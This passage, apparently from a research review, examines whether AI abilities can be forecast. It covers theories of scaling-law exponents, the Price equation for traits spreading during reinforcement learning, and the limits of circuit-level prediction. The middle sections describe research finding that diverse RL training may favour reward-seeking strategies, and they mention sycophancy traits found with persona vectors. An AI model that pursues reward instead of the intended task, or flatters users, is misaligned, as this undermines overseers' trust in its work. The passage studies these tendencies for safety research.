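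The scaling law follows in a few steps. Rank the skills by how often text requires them, and suppose that the frequency of skill number k is proportional to 1/k^(1+α). If a network learns the n most common skills, the loss from all the others is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, so:

extra loss from limited size ∝ 1/N^α

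If each skill also requires a fixed number of examples, a similar calculation for the amount of training data D gives:

extra loss from limited data ∝ 1/D^(α/(1+α))

The theory therefore links two exponents that a curve fitter would estimate separately. At least in its simplest form, it doesn't match the corrected Chinchilla fit. That fit has an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, from which the theory predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. The original, faulty fit came closer, with 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, where the theory predicts 0.25.

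Liu and colleagues (2025) start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share dimensions. Features that overlap interfere with each other. In a network of width m, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters, N, grows as m³, and the loss from interference falls as 1/N^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35.

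Both theories came after researchers had measured the scaling laws, so matching a known exponent counts as explanation rather than prediction. Changing the mix of training data could test the theories against each other. In the quantisation model, the exponent depends on how much more often text requires some skills than others, so a different mix should change it. If interference between heavily overlapping features causes the loss, changing the mix should affect the exponent much less.

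Neither theory currently predicts which abilities the next model will have. In principle the quantisation model could, but someone would first have to identify the skills and count how often the training text requires them. To predict particular abilities, forecasters still fit curves. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability appear earlier. Researchers fitted a curve to how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

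### Which traits does reinforcement learning spread?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen habits that developers never meant to encourage. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such habits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

change in a trait's share = covariance between the trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a confident tone, and these earn a reward 60% of the time, while other answers earn one 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.52, and the covariance between tone and reward is 0.016. If training reweights the answers in proportion to their rewards, the share of confident answers rises by 3 percentage points, to 23%. The paper uses the equation to account for changes. It would work as a forecast over many steps only if someone could also predict how the link between tone and reward will change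 as the model does.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward instead of just doing what has worked. It suggests that more diverse training makes this more likely. For example, suppose training has 1,000 updates, and each one adds 2% to the weight of every strategy that works in its environment. With one environment, a specialised strategy and a general one grow equally, so whichever was more common stays ahead. With ten environments, each specialised strategy gains from only 100 updates and grows about sevenfold, while the general strategy gains from all 1,000 and grows about 400 million-fold. It would overtake a specialised strategy that had started a million times more common.

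In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework that leads to a similar prediction. With computing held fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction applies to models that nobody has trained yet, and a developer could test it by changing only the number of environments. However, it describes a general tendency and doesn't identify the circuits that would produce it.

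Extrapolation works well within a single training run. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that uses a short early stretch of reinforcement learning to extrapolate the final change in the model's parameters. It made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The method uses the network's internals, but it extends a trend in the parameters without explaining what they do.

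### Are large networks too complex?

The main objection to circuit-level prediction is that a large network has too many interacting parts. Barez and colleagues note that it can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips just to train a simplified replacement for a 9-billion-parameter model that makes its circuits easier to read. The replacement may also compute the same outputs in a different way, so a circuit found in it might not exist in the original.

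Gaps in explanations also compound. If a task needs five circuits in a row and researchers can explain 80% of what each does, they might explain only a third of the whole. Gross and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in their proofs about a one-layer network.

Barez and colleagues report that tools based on a network's internals often get worse when inputs differ from those used to develop them. A circuit that researchers identified on one set of prompts may work differently on another. This undermines the usual case for mechanistic models, which is that they should hold up better in unfamiliar conditions.

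One reply is that forecasters don't need to understand everything. Meteorologists predict storms without following individual molecules, and a few well-chosen internal quantities might be enough to predict a network's behaviour. The best evidence comes from persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers compared training data with these directions before fine-tuning real language models, and identified data that would give a model an unwanted trait. This is a useful prediction, but as in the battery study, it relied on a statistical relation.

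Another reply, proposed by the Alignment Research Center, is to have computers do the analysis. This avoids the limits of human patience, but so far it has beaten sampling only on untrained networks. Developers could also train networks to have fewer connections, which makes their circuits much smaller, but according to Barez and colleagues, such training is unstable and hard to scale up.

Defenders of circuit research also argue that small and large models share mechanisms, so researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones. Induction heads partly support this, since they appear in models of very different sizes and the timing formula works without a term for size. Barez and colleagues add that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across repeated training runs with different random seeds, although some runs differ substantially.

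The argument is weakest for abilities that small models don't have, the ones forecasters most want to know about. Researchers can't inspect a circuit that no network has formed yet. To predict it, they would need a theory of which circuits training will produce from given data. The closest to such a theory are Varma and colleagues' work on grokking and the experiments on repeated text, both in very small networks.
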